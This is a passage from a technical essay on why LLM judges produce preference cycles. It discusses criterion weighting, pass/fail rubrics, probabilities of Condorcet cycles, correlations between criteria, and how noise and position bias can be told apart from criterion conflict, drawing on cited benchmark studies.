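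With a threshold, the two-thirds limit on support for the weakest win in a cycle of three also no longer applies. The limit depends on every criterion taking a side in every pair, and so opposing at least one of the wins. In the example with the threshold of 1.5, correctness abstains on A against B and on B against C and favours A over C, so it opposes none of the three wins.

Suppose correctness has a weight of 0.9 and concision 0.1, and each comparison counts only the criteria that favour one option over the other. The option with most of the counted weight wins. B beats A and C beats B with 100 per cent of that weight, because only concision counts in those comparisons. A beats C with 90 per cent, because correctness favours A. Every win in the cycle therefore has at least 90 per cent support, and increasing the weight of correctness would bring the lowest level of support closer to 100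 per cent.

Without abstentions, a criterion with 90 per cent of the weight would decide every pair and rule out cycles. If it abstains on near-ties, a criterion with hardly any weight can settle enough pairs to complete a cycle. The limit returns if each abstention counts as half a vote for each side. The three wins then have supports of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.90, which add up to 2 as before.

Analysts looking for cycles sometimes allow criteria to abstain. When Gordienko and colleagues searched benchmark results, they counted a metric's vote between two models only if the scores differed by more than a small tolerance. They also measured each cycle's robustness by the smallest lead among the metrics that supported its wins. This measure leaves out the metrics that abstained, and one with a lead just below the tolerance could still break a cycle if the scores changed slightly.

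### Weights that change, and gates that don't

A judge can add up scores faithfully in every comparison and still produce a cycle if it uses different weights for different pairs. X then beats Y when

w₁(X, Y)[s₁(X) − s₁(Y)] + … + wₙ(X, Y)[sₙ(X) − sₙ(Y)] > 0.

In the jumper example, changing the weights in one comparison is enough to produce a cycle. With equal weights, B beats C and C beats A. If the judge then compares A with B using weights of 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.2 for each of the other criteria, A beats B by 0.6 × 3 − 0.2 × 6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8, which completes the cycle. The judge could give helpfulness more weight in this comparison if the contrast between A's clear steps and B's digression drew attention to it.

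If each of two answers is better on some criterion, some weights favour the first and others favour the second. Weights that depend on the pair can therefore produce any verdict except a win for an answer that is worse on some criterion and better on none. The threshold rule is a special case that puts all the weight on correctness when the difference in correctness is large enough, and all of it on concision otherwise.

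The change can also be random, as in the mixture of rankings that Chawla and colleagues tested. Random switching between rankings limits the win rates around a cycle, but a judge whose weights depend systematically on the pair can produce the same cycle every time.

Unlike a threshold, a pass/fail gate can't produce a cycle, whatever the scores. Suppose an answer needs at least 5 for correctness to pass, any answer that passes beats any that fails, and the sum of the scores decides between answers with the same result. In the jumper example, A fails with 3, so the order is B, C, A. This rule can't cycle because it amounts to giving every answer that passes a bonus larger than any possible difference between sums, then ranking all the answers by the resulting totals.

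The gate prevents cycles because it applies to each answer separately. If an answer instead passes when its correctness is within 1.5 of the other answer's, the same answer can pass in one comparison and fail in the next, and cycles become possible again.

### Pass/fail criteria

If every criterion is pass or fail, criterion majority cannot produce a cycle, however many criteria there are. Write a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. A criterion favours X over Y only if X passes it and Y fails, so X's mark minus Y's is +1 when the criterion favours X, −1 when it favours Y, and 0 when both pass or both fail. Adding these differences over all the criteria gives

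criteria favouring X − criteria favouring Y = passes of X − passes of Y.

X therefore wins the count exactly when it passes more criteria than the other answer. Each answer passes a fixed number of criteria, so preferences based on that number cannot form a cycle. The same proof works for unequal weights if we replace the number of passes with the total weight of the criteria an answer passes.

This does not conflict with Tversky's theorem, which concerns scores that vary continuously. Two options can differ on a pass/fail criterion only by −1, 0 or +1, and the values of any difference function that treats leads and deficits alike lie on a straight line at those three points. So when every criterion is pass/fail, every rule in the additive-difference model becomes a weighted sum.

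Adding a third grade makes majority cycles possible again. On a scale of poor, fair and good, each criterion can rank three answers in a different order, which is enough to produce Condorcet's pattern. A single graded criterion can also produce a cycle if it has more weight than the others. Suppose a graded criterion counts 1.5 times as much as each of two pass/fail criteria. Answer A is good and passes neither of the two, B is fair and passes one, and C is poor and passes both. A beats B and B beats C by 1.5 to 1, but C beats A by 2 to 1.5.

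The result also requires each answer to keep the same marks in every comparison. A pairwise judge may mark an answer complete beside a very short one and incomplete beside a very long one. Its verdicts can then form a cycle even though it gives only passes and fails.

### Judges and the forbidden majority

In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested how judges combine criteria when nobody has told them how to settle a conflict. Their benchmark, TradeoffBench, contains 4,200 pairs of answers to simple generated tasks, such as adding numbers or converting units. Each answer passes or fails on correctness, completeness, format, concision and the use of a required word. The criteria conflict in 1,345 pairs, where each answer passes at least one criterion that the other fails. For example, both answers may correctly state that 66 is larger than 11, but one includes all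 the required working and is too long, while the other is short and omits some of the working.

The main experiment gave the judges only a list of which answer each criterion favoured, to rule out mistakes in reading the answers. Their instructions were to name a winner only if it was ahead on at least one criterion and behind on none, and to report the case as undetermined if the criteria conflicted. They were not to use weights, priorities or majority voting.

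Six open-weight models judged the pairs without extended reasoning. All of them were right on every pair without a conflict. On the 1,345 conflicts, the share of cases in which a model named a winner ranged from 9 per cent for Mistral-Small-24B to 81 per cent for GLM-4-9B. The models named 2,233 winners in total, but only 577 of these choices were order-stable, meaning that the model picked the same answer when the two swapped places. All 577 went to the answer ahead on more criteria, so no model made an order-stable choice when each answer led on the same number.

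This is strong evidence that the judges' stable choices followed the balance of criteria, even when this went against their instructions. However, the 577 choices are not independent, because the same pairs recur across models. The order of the answers in the prompt could also hide a majority rule, as well as create the appearance of a preference. For example, Mistral-Small-24B made no choices that stayed the same when the answers were swapped, but it named a winner only when the answer favored by most criteria came first.

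The tendency almost disappeared when Pan and colleagues turned reasoning on. They gave three models every possible combination of results on the five criteria, and the models broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgments of conflicting cases. The models also judged all 3,402 cases without a conflict correctly, so they were not following the rule by always refusing to choose.

In ordinary use, a judge is rarely given such a strict rule. When the prompt contained the answers themselves and didn't specify how to trade off the criteria, the frontier model GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner in 176 of 400 presentations of conflicting pairs. In 119 of those 176, its response didn't include an explanation of how it had resolved the conflict. When the prompt contained the strict rule, it picked no winners. Reasoning therefore helps a model follow a rule but doesn't supply one when the prompt leaves it out,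 and readers can't tell from a verdict alone which rule produced it.

TradeoffBench cannot show whether judges count criteria in the way that produces cycles. Its criteria are pass/fail, so the answer that wins on more criteria also has the higher equal-weight sum, as Pan and colleagues point out. The 577 choices fit both rules, and neither rule can produce a cycle with exact pass/fail marks. Telling the rules apart would require graded scores for which the two rules pick different answers, as with answers A and B about the jumper, where A is ahead on two of the three criteria but B has the higher total.

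### The weights judges apply implicitly

If one criterion dominates a judge's verdicts, the others are unlikely to produce a cycle. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked judges which of two answers they preferred overall and on each of five criteria, without telling them how to weigh the criteria. Across a set of language models, the correlation between the overall score and each criterion's score, averaged over four judges, was 0.999 for style, 0.963 for completeness, 0.881 for correctness, 0.727 for safety and 0.114 for conciseness.

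These correlations don't measure how much weight each criterion gets, because a judge may give an answer it likes good marks on every criterion, and a model that writes in a good style may also be more accurate. The scores also describe whole models, so a criterion can decide many individual comparisons without affecting the correlation much.

Feuer and colleagues ran a second, more direct experiment, in which they changed one model's answers and measured how far its score fell. Adding a factual error to each answer lowered the score by 13 per cent, making the answers as short as possible lowered it by 63 per cent, and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96 per cent. The judge evidently penalised an unpleasant tone much more than a factual error. But the size of each effect also depends on how drastic the change was, and the judges were models from 2023 and 2024.

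Much more recent and detailed estimates come from Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*. They asked 21 judges for overall verdicts on about 50,000 pairs of answers and, separately, which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, empathy or factual accuracy. For 19 of the judges, they then fitted a formula that predicts the verdicts from the attributes:

probability of choosing the first answer = σ(b + w₁d₁ + … + w₈₇d₈₇).

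Each d is +1 if the first answer has more of the attribute, −1 if the second has more, and 0 if the judge gave no reply that was the same in both orders. The function σ turns the sum into a probability, and b allows for a general preference for one position. Apart from b, the sum is a weighted count of attributes, with negative weights for those the judge dislikes. This rule predicts about 82 per cent of the verdicts correctly, and rules of this form can produce cycles.

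This doesn't show that the judges count attributes. The formula omits the sizes of the differences, so a weighted sum of graded scores might predict the verdicts as well or better. Cao and colleagues also caution that a linear formula can fit the verdicts well even if the judges don't combine attributes linearly. The judges may weigh attributes differently depending on the question, or attend to combinations of attributes.

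Cao and colleagues estimated each judge's weights from different halves of the data and got very similar results, but the weights differed between judges. Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, while Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. The similarity between halves makes it unlikely that a judge's weights are random, although they could still change from pair to pair and have the same average in both halves.

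The judges' replies also suggest that a criterion often favours neither option. Each of the 19 judges gave an order-stable reply in only 27 to 64 per cent of its comparisons of single attributes. If an attribute has no effect on the overall verdict when it favours neither option, then even a heavily weighted attribute leaves many pairs to be decided by the others, as correctness does in the threshold example. But Cao and colleagues collected the attribute comparisons in separate prompts, so a judge's verdict may still have depended on a difference it could not report consistently.

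For some judges, the listed criteria explain little of the verdict under any weighting. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) measures how much of the variation in a judge's overall verdicts can be predicted from its own scores on each criterion, using either a weighted sum or a formula that also includes squares and products of the scores. The share ranges from 10 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-32B to 74 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. The rest could come from noise, unlisted criteria, or weights that change between answers. If a judge at the low end of this range produced cycles, they could not be reliably predicted from its scores on the listed criteria.

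## How often criteria conflict in this way

Choosing by a majority of criteria produces a cycle only when the criteria rank the answers in a particular pattern. If three criteria each ranked three answers at random, a cycle would occur in about one in 18 sets of answers. Real criteria are correlated, which usually makes cycles rarer but can make them more common.

### Random rankings

Three answers can be ranked in six orders, so three criteria can rank them in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways. Suppose the criteria have equal weight and each combination is equally likely. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A only if one criterion has the order A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each win needs the support of two criteria, so each criterion must support two of the three wins. Only these three orders do that, and two criteria with the same order would oppose the same win. The three orders can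 be assigned to the criteria in 6 ways, and the opposite cycle adds another 6, so 12 of the 216 combinations are cyclic, which is 1/18 or about 5.6 per cent.

With five criteria the same kind of count gives 540 cyclic combinations out of 7,776, or 6.9 per cent. As the number of criteria grows, the rate approaches 8.8 per cent. To see why, note that if no pair ties, either the three answers form a cycle or one of them beats both others. A criterion that ranks A first or last, as two thirds of them do, gives A the same result against B as against C. This makes the correlation between the two results 1/3. With many criteria, A's leads over B and C are approximately normally distributed, and the probability that both are positive is

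1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/2π ≈ 0.304.

Each of the three answers has a 0.304 probability of beating both others, so the probability that there is a winner is 3 × 0.304 = 0.912, and the probability of a cycle is 0.088.

Voting theorists call the assumption of equally likely rankings "impartial culture". *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (2020) uses it and recommends a book by Gehrlein for its many results. Other definitions of randomness give other rates. *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) assumes instead that every way of dividing the voters among the six orders is equally likely. The rate of cycles then approaches 1/16, or 6.3 per cent, as the number of voters grows. With three criteria, 2 of the 56 possible divisions are cyclic, or 3.6 per cent.

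Cycles can be more common than under either assumption. If the rankings on three criteria were drawn at random from only the three orders in Condorcet's pattern, 6 of the 27 possible combinations, or 22 per cent, would be cyclic.

Cycles are also more likely when the answers are closely matched. *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) finds that they are most likely when all the pairwise contests are almost tied. With many criteria, the eight possible combinations of results for three pairs then become about equally likely, and two of the eight are cycles, so the rate approaches 25 per cent. With three criteria, the closest possible result is two to one. All three contests end two to one in 102 of the 216 combinations of rankings, and 12 of those 102 are cycles, or 11.8 per cent. A judge may therefore produce cycles more often when it compares several good answers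 from the same model than when it compares answers from strong and weak models.

### More answers

Adding options increases the chance of a cycle somewhere among them. Gordienko and colleagues calculate that when three criteria each rank the options at random, the majority preferences contain a cycle 32 per cent of the time with five options and 86 per cent of the time with nine.

A developer who only wants the best answer can ignore cycles among the lower-ranked ones. The chance that one answer beats all the others falls more slowly than the chance that there are no cycles at all. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) cites a result by Fishburn that, under impartial culture, the chance of such a winner is still at least 63 per cent with seven options. By a general formula in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (2022), with three criteria and a large number n of answers,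 this chance falls in proportion to 1/√n, so it halves when the number of answers quadruples.

A rough argument gives the same result. Suppose answer A is in the top fraction x of answers on one criterion, y on another and z on the third. When these fractions are small, the probability that another answer outranks A on at least two criteria is about xy + yz + xz. For A to beat all the others, this probability can't be much more than 1/n, so x, y and z must typically be about 1/√n. The probability that a given answer does that well on all three criteria is about (1/√n)³. Any of the n answers could be the winner, so the probability that one of them beats all the others is about n × (1/√n)³ = 1/√n.

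### Criteria that tend to agree

For most answers, it is wrong to assume that the criteria are independent. An answer that misreads the question is likely to be unhelpful, incorrect and incomplete, so it will tend to rank low on all three criteria. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* reports that impartial culture is considered highly unrealistic for voters too. It cites a review of 37 studies published between 1955 and 2009. The review concluded that Condorcet's paradox probably isn't widespread.

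A simple model shows the effect. Suppose that with probability q all three criteria give the same ranking, and that otherwise they rank independently. A cycle is possible only when they rank independently, so its probability is

(1 − q)/18.

At q = 0.8 this is 1.1 per cent, or about one set of three answers in 90.

Agreement prevents cycles because any two criteria in Condorcet's pattern disagree on two of the three pairs of answers. Their Spearman's rank correlation on those three answers is therefore −0.5, on a scale from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. If two of three equally weighted criteria always agree, they decide every comparison and there are no cycles. Cycles are also impossible if two of the criteria have exactly opposite orders, because those two cancel out and the third decides every comparison.

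It is tempting to read a cycle rate off the average correlation between criteria, but the same average can go with very different rates. In the model above, the average correlation is q. Suppose instead that each criterion separately follows a common ranking with probability r, and otherwise ranks at random. The average correlation is then r². There can be no cycle if two or more criteria follow the common ranking, so the probability of one is

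(1 − r)²(1 + 2r)/18.

When the average correlation is 0.6, cycles occur in 2.2 per cent of sets if the criteria all follow the common ranking together, and in 0.7 per cent if each follows it separately. In the most extreme case, where the criteria either agree completely or form a cycle, the same average correlation allows cycles in 27 per cent of sets.

### Correlations in human and model scores

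The HelpSteer datasets contain human scores for answers from language models. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) recruited about 1,000 people in the United States to score answers from 0 to 4 on five attributes, including helpfulness. At least three people scored each answer. The table shows how closely the other four attributes correlated with helpfulness in this dataset and in the original *HelpSteer* (2023).

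| Correlation with helpfulness | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

If helpfulness and correctness are this close, they will usually agree about two answers and outvote any third criterion. Concision would be nearly independent, since verbosity has almost no correlation with helpfulness, but three criteria can't produce a cycle unless the other two also disagree with each other. Coherence may often favor neither answer, because its average score in HelpSteer2 was 3.64 out of 4 and many pairs of answers probably tie.

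These correlations combine answers to many different prompts, which probably makes the criteria seem to agree more than they do among answers to one prompt. A hard question can lower an answer's scores for both helpfulness and correctness, which raises the correlation without showing how the criteria would rank several answers to that question. A cycle needs at least three answers to the same prompt, so HelpSteer2, which has only two per prompt, can't be used to measure how often cycles occur. One could count them directly in the original dataset, which has four.

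Language-model judges can produce even higher correlations. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, asked four judges to score models' answers for correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style on the 500 questions of Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of difficult user requests. They instructed the judges not to mix the criteria, but in one setting the rank correlations averaged over the judges were still above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria. If three of the five criteria always gave the same order, an equal-weight majority vote would follow that order and could never produce a cycle.

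A correlation of 0.93 still leaves room for disagreement, and this one probably overstates the agreement among similar answers. The judges scored each answer against a baseline model's answer to the same question rather than ranking several competing answers. The models in that setting also ranged from OPT-125M, a very small model from 2022, to GPT-4, and almost any criterion would rank GPT-4 higher.

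Criteria were less closely related in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), which analysed 210 attempts at consulting tasks. Correlations between the five criteria in its rubric ranged from 0.45 to 0.74, averaging about 0.60, and the paper estimates that the rubric measures two or three underlying qualities. This leaves more room for the systematic disagreement that cycles require than a single underlying quality would, since the criteria would then differ mostly by noise.

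Part of the agreement between criteria may come from the judge instead of the answers. A halo effect occurs when a rater's overall impression influences the score for each criterion. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested for this in essay marking and found correlations between scores for different traits of 0.48 to 0.79 for language-model judges and 0.54 to 0.74 for one group of human raters. Much of this correlation arises because good writers tend to be good at several things. After adjusting for the overall quality of the essays, the judges' scores for different traits still had an average correlation of 0.26, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 for individual judges.

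A halo effect reduces cycles in a judge's scores without reducing the real conflicts between the answers. A developer who tries to remove it, say by asking about each criterion in a separate prompt, could find more majority cycles. The increase may be small, since when Feuer and colleagues had judges score criteria one at a time, the scores changed a lot but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same.

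Rubrics can also contain near-duplicates. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) tested whether the verdicts on two criteria were still related after accounting for the answer's overall quality. Among the most similarly worded pairs of criteria, redundancy was 3.4 to 11.9 percentage points more common than expected by chance. In a majority count, two criteria that always agree act as one criterion with their combined weight, so a long rubric may have fewer independent votes than it has criteria.

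### Single-peaked rankings

Even strongly conflicting criteria never produce a cycle if their conflicts follow a single dimension, such as length. Suppose the judge has a short, a medium and a long answer to the question about the jumper. Each criterion has one ideal length, and an answer ranks lower the further it is from that length in either direction. The short answer might rank highest on concision, the medium one on helpfulness and the long one on completeness. Social choice theorists call such rankings single-peaked.

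No criterion can then rank the medium answer last. If the short answer beats the medium one, most criteria rank it above the medium one. Those criteria must rank the short answer first, because none of them ranks the medium one last, so the short answer also beats the long one. By the same reasoning, if the long answer beats the medium one, it also beats the short one. If neither beats the medium answer, the medium answer beats both. In all three cases one answer beats the other two, so there is no cycle.

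This argument assumes an odd number of equally weighted criteria, so that no two answers can tie. It also covers larger sets of answers, because a longer cycle would contain a cycle of three. Duncan Black proved the general result for voters in 1948. With an even number of criteria, ties can prevent a complete ranking, but a strict cycle is still impossible.

The rankings in the worked example aren't single-peaked under any ordering of the answers, because each answer is last on one criterion (C on helpfulness, A on correctness and B on concision). But rankings that aren't single-peaked don't always produce a cycle. Each answer is last exactly once in 48 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, and only 12 of those 48 produce a cycle.

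The rankings are unlikely to be single-peaked by length on every criterion. A medium-length answer may contain the only factual error, so that it ranks last on correctness and the guarantee no longer holds. Single-peaked rankings are more plausible when the answers are versions of the same text with different amounts of detail.

### Cycles among benchmark metrics

Gordienko and colleagues looked for cycles and single-peaked rankings in HELM MMLU, a set of results for 23 language models on multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They found at least one cycle in 51 of the subjects. The cycle among GPT-4, Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5 on formal logic comes from this data.

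A subject can have a cycle even if three models compared on three metrics rarely form one, because the search covered many combinations. For each subject, it included every set of three metrics from a list of six, and every set of three models with complete data. With 22 models, that makes 20 × 1,540 = 30,800 combinations, and one cycle was enough for the subject to count. Even if only one combination in 10,000 were cyclic, a subject would have about three cycles on average. Treating near-ties as abstentions may also have added some cycles.

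In a separate analysis of the same data, Gordienko and colleagues paired each of 83 sets of three to nine models with each of 42 sets of three to six metrics, drawn from four measures of accuracy, response time and output length. With ties broken alphabetically by model name, the rankings were single-peaked on all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 resulting settings, or 41 per cent. With ties broken in reverse alphabetical order, the number was 1,342, and 1,208 settings met the condition under both orders.

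The researchers also tested for cycles directly, one subject at a time. The table shows how often the majority preferences of three metrics contained a cycle, compared with random rankings.

| | HELM MMLU | Random rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Three models | 1.7% | 5.6% |
| Five models | 6.0% | 32.4% |
| Nine models | 20.0% | 85.8% |

The low rates in the middle column depend heavily on which metrics the researchers combined. The four accuracy measures are nearly the same, differing mainly in how strictly they match the model's output to the correct answer. Across all sizes of model set, three accuracy measures essentially never produced a cycle. Two accuracy measures with either time or length produced cycles in 0.06 per cent of cases, and one accuracy measure with both time and length did so in 19 per cent.

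Nearly all the cycles come from the fifth of the sets of three metrics that combine one accuracy measure with time and length. The rate of 1.7 per cent for three models therefore corresponds to about 8 per cent within that fifth, which is higher than the rate for random rankings. Only one set of nine models was tested. Its rate of 20 per cent is exactly what would result if every set of metrics combining accuracy, time and length produced a cycle on every subject and no other set did.

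Two other benchmarks, which compare simpler machine-learning methods, show a similar difference. On PMLB, where the metrics were accuracy and two kinds of robustness, comparing six methods by a majority of the metrics gave a complete, transitive ranking on 51 of 63 datasets. On OpenML, where the metrics were accuracy, training time and prediction time, comparing seven methods in the same way gave such a ranking on 40 of 80 datasets.

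These results suggest that a rubric of helpfulness, correctness and concision would rarely produce a cycle, because helpfulness and correctness would usually agree, as two accuracy measures do. The worked example about the jumper would then be unusual. A rubric of correctness, concision and friendliness might produce more cycles if doing well on one criterion tends to mean doing worse on another.

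HELM's metrics are only loosely comparable to a judge's criteria. A judge reading an answer does not see how long it took to produce. In the formal-logic cycle, the average output lengths were 1.00, 1.17 and 2.00 bytes, so the ranking by brevity depended on differences of at most one byte. A halo effect can also influence all of a judge's scores, whereas accuracy and time are measured separately.

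## Telling criterion conflict from noise and order effects

A judge can produce a cycle without weighing any criteria against each other. It may choose partly at random, favour the answer in a particular position, or have to pick one of two equally good answers. It may also be inconsistent on a single criterion. Most published counts of cycles don't include enough information to tell these causes apart.

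### Random slips and near-ties

Suppose a judge ranks three answers A, B, C, but in each comparison has an independent chance p of naming the wrong one. Its verdicts form a cycle if it gets only the comparison of A with C wrong, which has probability p(1 − p)², or if it gets only that comparison right, which has probability p²(1 − p). Together these give

p(1 − p).

A judge that gets 5 per cent of comparisons wrong produces cycles in 4.75 per cent of triples, and one that chooses at random produces them in 25 per cent. Occasional errors can therefore explain a cycle rate of a few per cent.

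Slips are more likely when answers are nearly equal, so noise should produce most of its cycles among such answers. But majority cycles are also more common among closely matched answers, so a cycle rate that rises as the answers get closer doesn't help distinguish noise from criterion conflict.

Requiring judges to pick a winner adds to the noise. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) gives its judges a "no preference" option for this reason. It also presents each pair in both orders and picks a winner at random if the verdicts disagree. These random picks can create new cycles, because a triple has a one-in-four chance of being cyclic if all three pairs are decided at random.

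Recording disagreements as ties avoids this but creates another inconsistency. Suppose a judge can only detect differences in quality above 0.5, and three answers have qualities of 8.0, 7.6 and 7.2. It will call the first two equal and the last two equal, but prefer the first to the last. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the inconsistencies in its pairwise comparisons came from ties. A judge with one consistent ranking and limited precision would produce many such inconsistencies.

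Asking the same question again reveals only some of the noise. At temperature zero, where a model picks its most probable next word, a judge will usually repeat its mistakes. Rewording the question can expose more of them. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (Huang, Sun and Yang, 2026) rephrases each prompt several times without changing its meaning and discards the versions that lead to too many cycles. If a cycle disappears when the prompt is rephrased, a stable conflict between criteria probably didn't cause it.

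### Position in the prompt

If a judge always picks the first answer and the order within each pair is random, a quarter of its triples will be cyclic, the same rate as for coin tosses. If the answers always appear in the same relative order, such as A before B before C, the judge will produce no cycles.

A judge that uses position only to decide close cases can produce a cycle, even with one criterion and a fixed order. Suppose A scores 8 for correctness, B 7 and C 6. The judge picks the higher-scoring answer if the scores differ by more than 1.5, and otherwise picks the second answer in the prompt. If the pairs appear as A and B, B and C, and A and C, it will choose B, then C, then A. This works like the threshold rule for correctness and concision, with position in place of concision. Repeating the comparisons would give the same cycle, but swapping the order within each pair would reveal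 the cause.

Some judges have strong position preferences. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined comparisons of summaries in which swapping the order affected the verdict. GPT-4o-mini had 329 such comparisons and picked the second summary both times in 273 of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 794 of 908.

Swapping the order of two answers can sometimes distinguish position bias from random error. If a judge picks its preferred answer with probability p each time, independently of the order, its two verdicts disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) uses this limit as a test, since random error alone can't produce a higher rate of disagreement. The rates for its Llama and Qwen judges were below the limit, so they could reflect either noise or a mild position bias.

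Other biases are harder to isolate. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) points out that swapping the order of the answers identifies the effect of position because the answers stay the same, but verdicts alone can't separate a bias towards some feature of an answer from a judgment of its quality. When looking for the causes of cycles, one can treat a bias towards long answers as another criterion, since it ranks the answers consistently and can conflict with the other criteria.

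### Cycles among closely matched models

Xu and colleagues measured inconsistency on the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval, with GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges. For each instruction, they compared answers from three models. They calculated the judge's probability of preferring each answer, averaged over both answer orders and two calls per order, and counted anything from 0.475 to 0.525 as a tie. They did this for four sets of models, chosen by how close the models were on AlpacaEval's leaderboard, and repeated the count without the tie band.

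| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo, no ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All far apart | 3.98% | 21.37% | 0.25% | 1.12% |
| Best far ahead, other two close | 5.96% | 22.48% | 1.24% | 0.25% |
| Best two close, third far behind | 3.98% | 22.86% | 0.99% | 1.86% |
| All close | 8.45% | 20.87% | 2.86% | 1.99% |

The rates with ties include much more than cycles. Three comparisons with three possible results each can turn out in 27 ways, and 14 of these don't fit any ranking, even one with ties. Only two of the 14 are strict cycles. The other twelve each contain at least one tie, for example when A beats B and B beats C but A ties with C. Without the tie band, almost every pair has a winner, so only strict cycles count as inconsistent.

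GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate of 21 to 23 per cent is therefore weak evidence of cycles, which occurred on at most 2 per cent of instructions. For over 96 per cent of instructions, at least one of the model's three preferences reversed when the answers swapped places. Averaging the probabilities from the two orders then often gave a value close to one half, which counted as a tie.

GPT-4-Turbo was less sensitive to order. It produced strict cycles on 23 instructions when all three models were close and on 2 when they were far apart. With the close models, its verdicts were all order-stable on 217 instructions, and only one of these had a cycle. The other 22 cycles were among the remaining 588 instructions.

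Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias is not the only cause of the cycles. They attribute the rest to the judge's "latent comparison criteria", which they think can work like rock, paper, scissors when answers are similar. They had no separate rankings by criterion, so they couldn't test whether the criteria conflicted on the instructions where the verdicts formed a cycle. A judge with a single ranking would also produce one cycle in 217 triples if about one in 200 of its verdicts were wrong.

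The low rate among order-stable verdicts isn't strong evidence against criterion conflict either. When the criteria are almost evenly divided, swapping the order of the answers may change the verdict, so keeping only order-stable verdicts could remove many cases where criteria conflict.

Xu and colleagues also had GPT-4-Turbo reason before giving its verdict. The number of instructions with three order-stable verdicts rose from 217 to 301, but the number of strict cycles also rose, from 23 to 47. All but one of the 47 cycles were on instructions with at least one order-sensitive verdict. These counts are consistent with the judge emphasising different criteria in its reasoning about different pairs, but also with small random differences in the reasoning deciding close cases.

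### Cycles on a single criterion

If conflict between criteria caused most cycles, judges should rarely produce them when comparing answers on one criterion. Gupta and Kumar tested four judges on 30 documents from SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries, with eight summaries of each document. Each judge compared every pair three times on each criterion and had to reply with only "A" or "B".

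Eight summaries make 56 triples. The table shows the percentage of triples that were cyclic and, in brackets, the percentage of documents with at least one cycle.

| Judge | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.8 (33) | 1.2 (37) | 3.3 (67) | 1.1 (37) |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.2 (50) | 2.5 (57) | 2.4 (60) | 2.3 (50) |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 4.1 (50) | 3.6 (63) | 3.4 (53) | 2.9 (53) |
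| GPT-4o-mini | 1.4 (47) | 1.3 (43) | 2.6 (53) | 2.0 (53) |

The theory of majority cycles assumes a transitive ranking on each criterion, but these results show that a judge's pairwise verdicts on a single criterion, such as coherence or fluency, may not produce one. An overall cycle rate of 2 per cent is therefore not evidence of conflict between criteria if the same judge has a similar rate on each criterion by itself.

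Forced choices between near-equal summaries are a plausible cause of cycles. SummEval's summaries are almost all fluent, and Llama-3.1-70B produced about four times as many cycles on fluency as on coherence. But the pattern doesn't hold for every judge, since Mistral-Small-3.1 had its highest cycle rate on coherence.

The cycles were concentrated in a few documents. On coherence, Mistral-Small-3.1's worst document had 17 cyclic triples. Eight summaries allow at most 20, and deciding each comparison by coin toss would give 14 on average. Gupta and Kumar say that this uneven distribution is not random noise, although elsewhere they describe the cycles as sparse noise. Noise could easily be uneven if some documents' summaries are harder to tell apart. One wrong verdict can also create several cycles. If a judge ranks eight summaries consistently except that it prefers the last to the first,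 those two form a cycle with each of the other six.

The order of the summaries may have contributed too, because Gupta and Kumar don't mention swapping them. GPT-4o-mini often favoured the second summary when *BayesJudge* tested it on the same collection. A preference like this can produce cycles on a single criterion, as in the example with correctness scores of 8, 7 and 6.

### Cycle rates for long answers

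Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, tested judges on questions that need detailed explanations. They asked each judge three times which of two answers people would prefer and took the majority verdict. The cycle rate was 4.7 per cent for GPT-4o, 12.2 per cent for Llama-4-Scout and 15.3 per cent for Gemini-2.5-Flash.

These rates may be higher than Gupta and Kumar's partly because of how Jahan and colleagues counted. If B beats both A and C, no verdict on A and C can complete a cycle, and they call such a case "not testable". If they excluded all triples in which B won or lost both comparisons, a judge that tosses coins would have a rate of 50 per cent instead of 25. If the labels A, B and C were also arbitrary, the three reported rates would correspond to about 1.6, 4.4 and 5.7 per cent of all triples.

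Order effects may explain some of the differences between the judges. Swapping the order of the answers reduced agreement with human choices by 2.0 percentage points for Gemini and 1.7 for Llama, and increased it by 0.5 for GPT-4o. Agreement fell more for the judges with more cycles, but three judges are too few to establish a relationship. Overall agreement can stay about the same even when many individual verdicts change.

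### Splitting verdicts into a ranking and a cycle

Counting cycles ignores how strongly the judge prefers one answer to another. *Can LLMs Rank?* describes the Hodge decomposition, which splits preferences into a part that fits a ranking and a cyclic part. It starts with each answer's margin over each other answer, such as its win rate minus 50 per cent. It then uses least squares to give the answers scores whose differences match the margins as closely as possible. The cyclic part is whatever remains of the margins after subtracting those differences.

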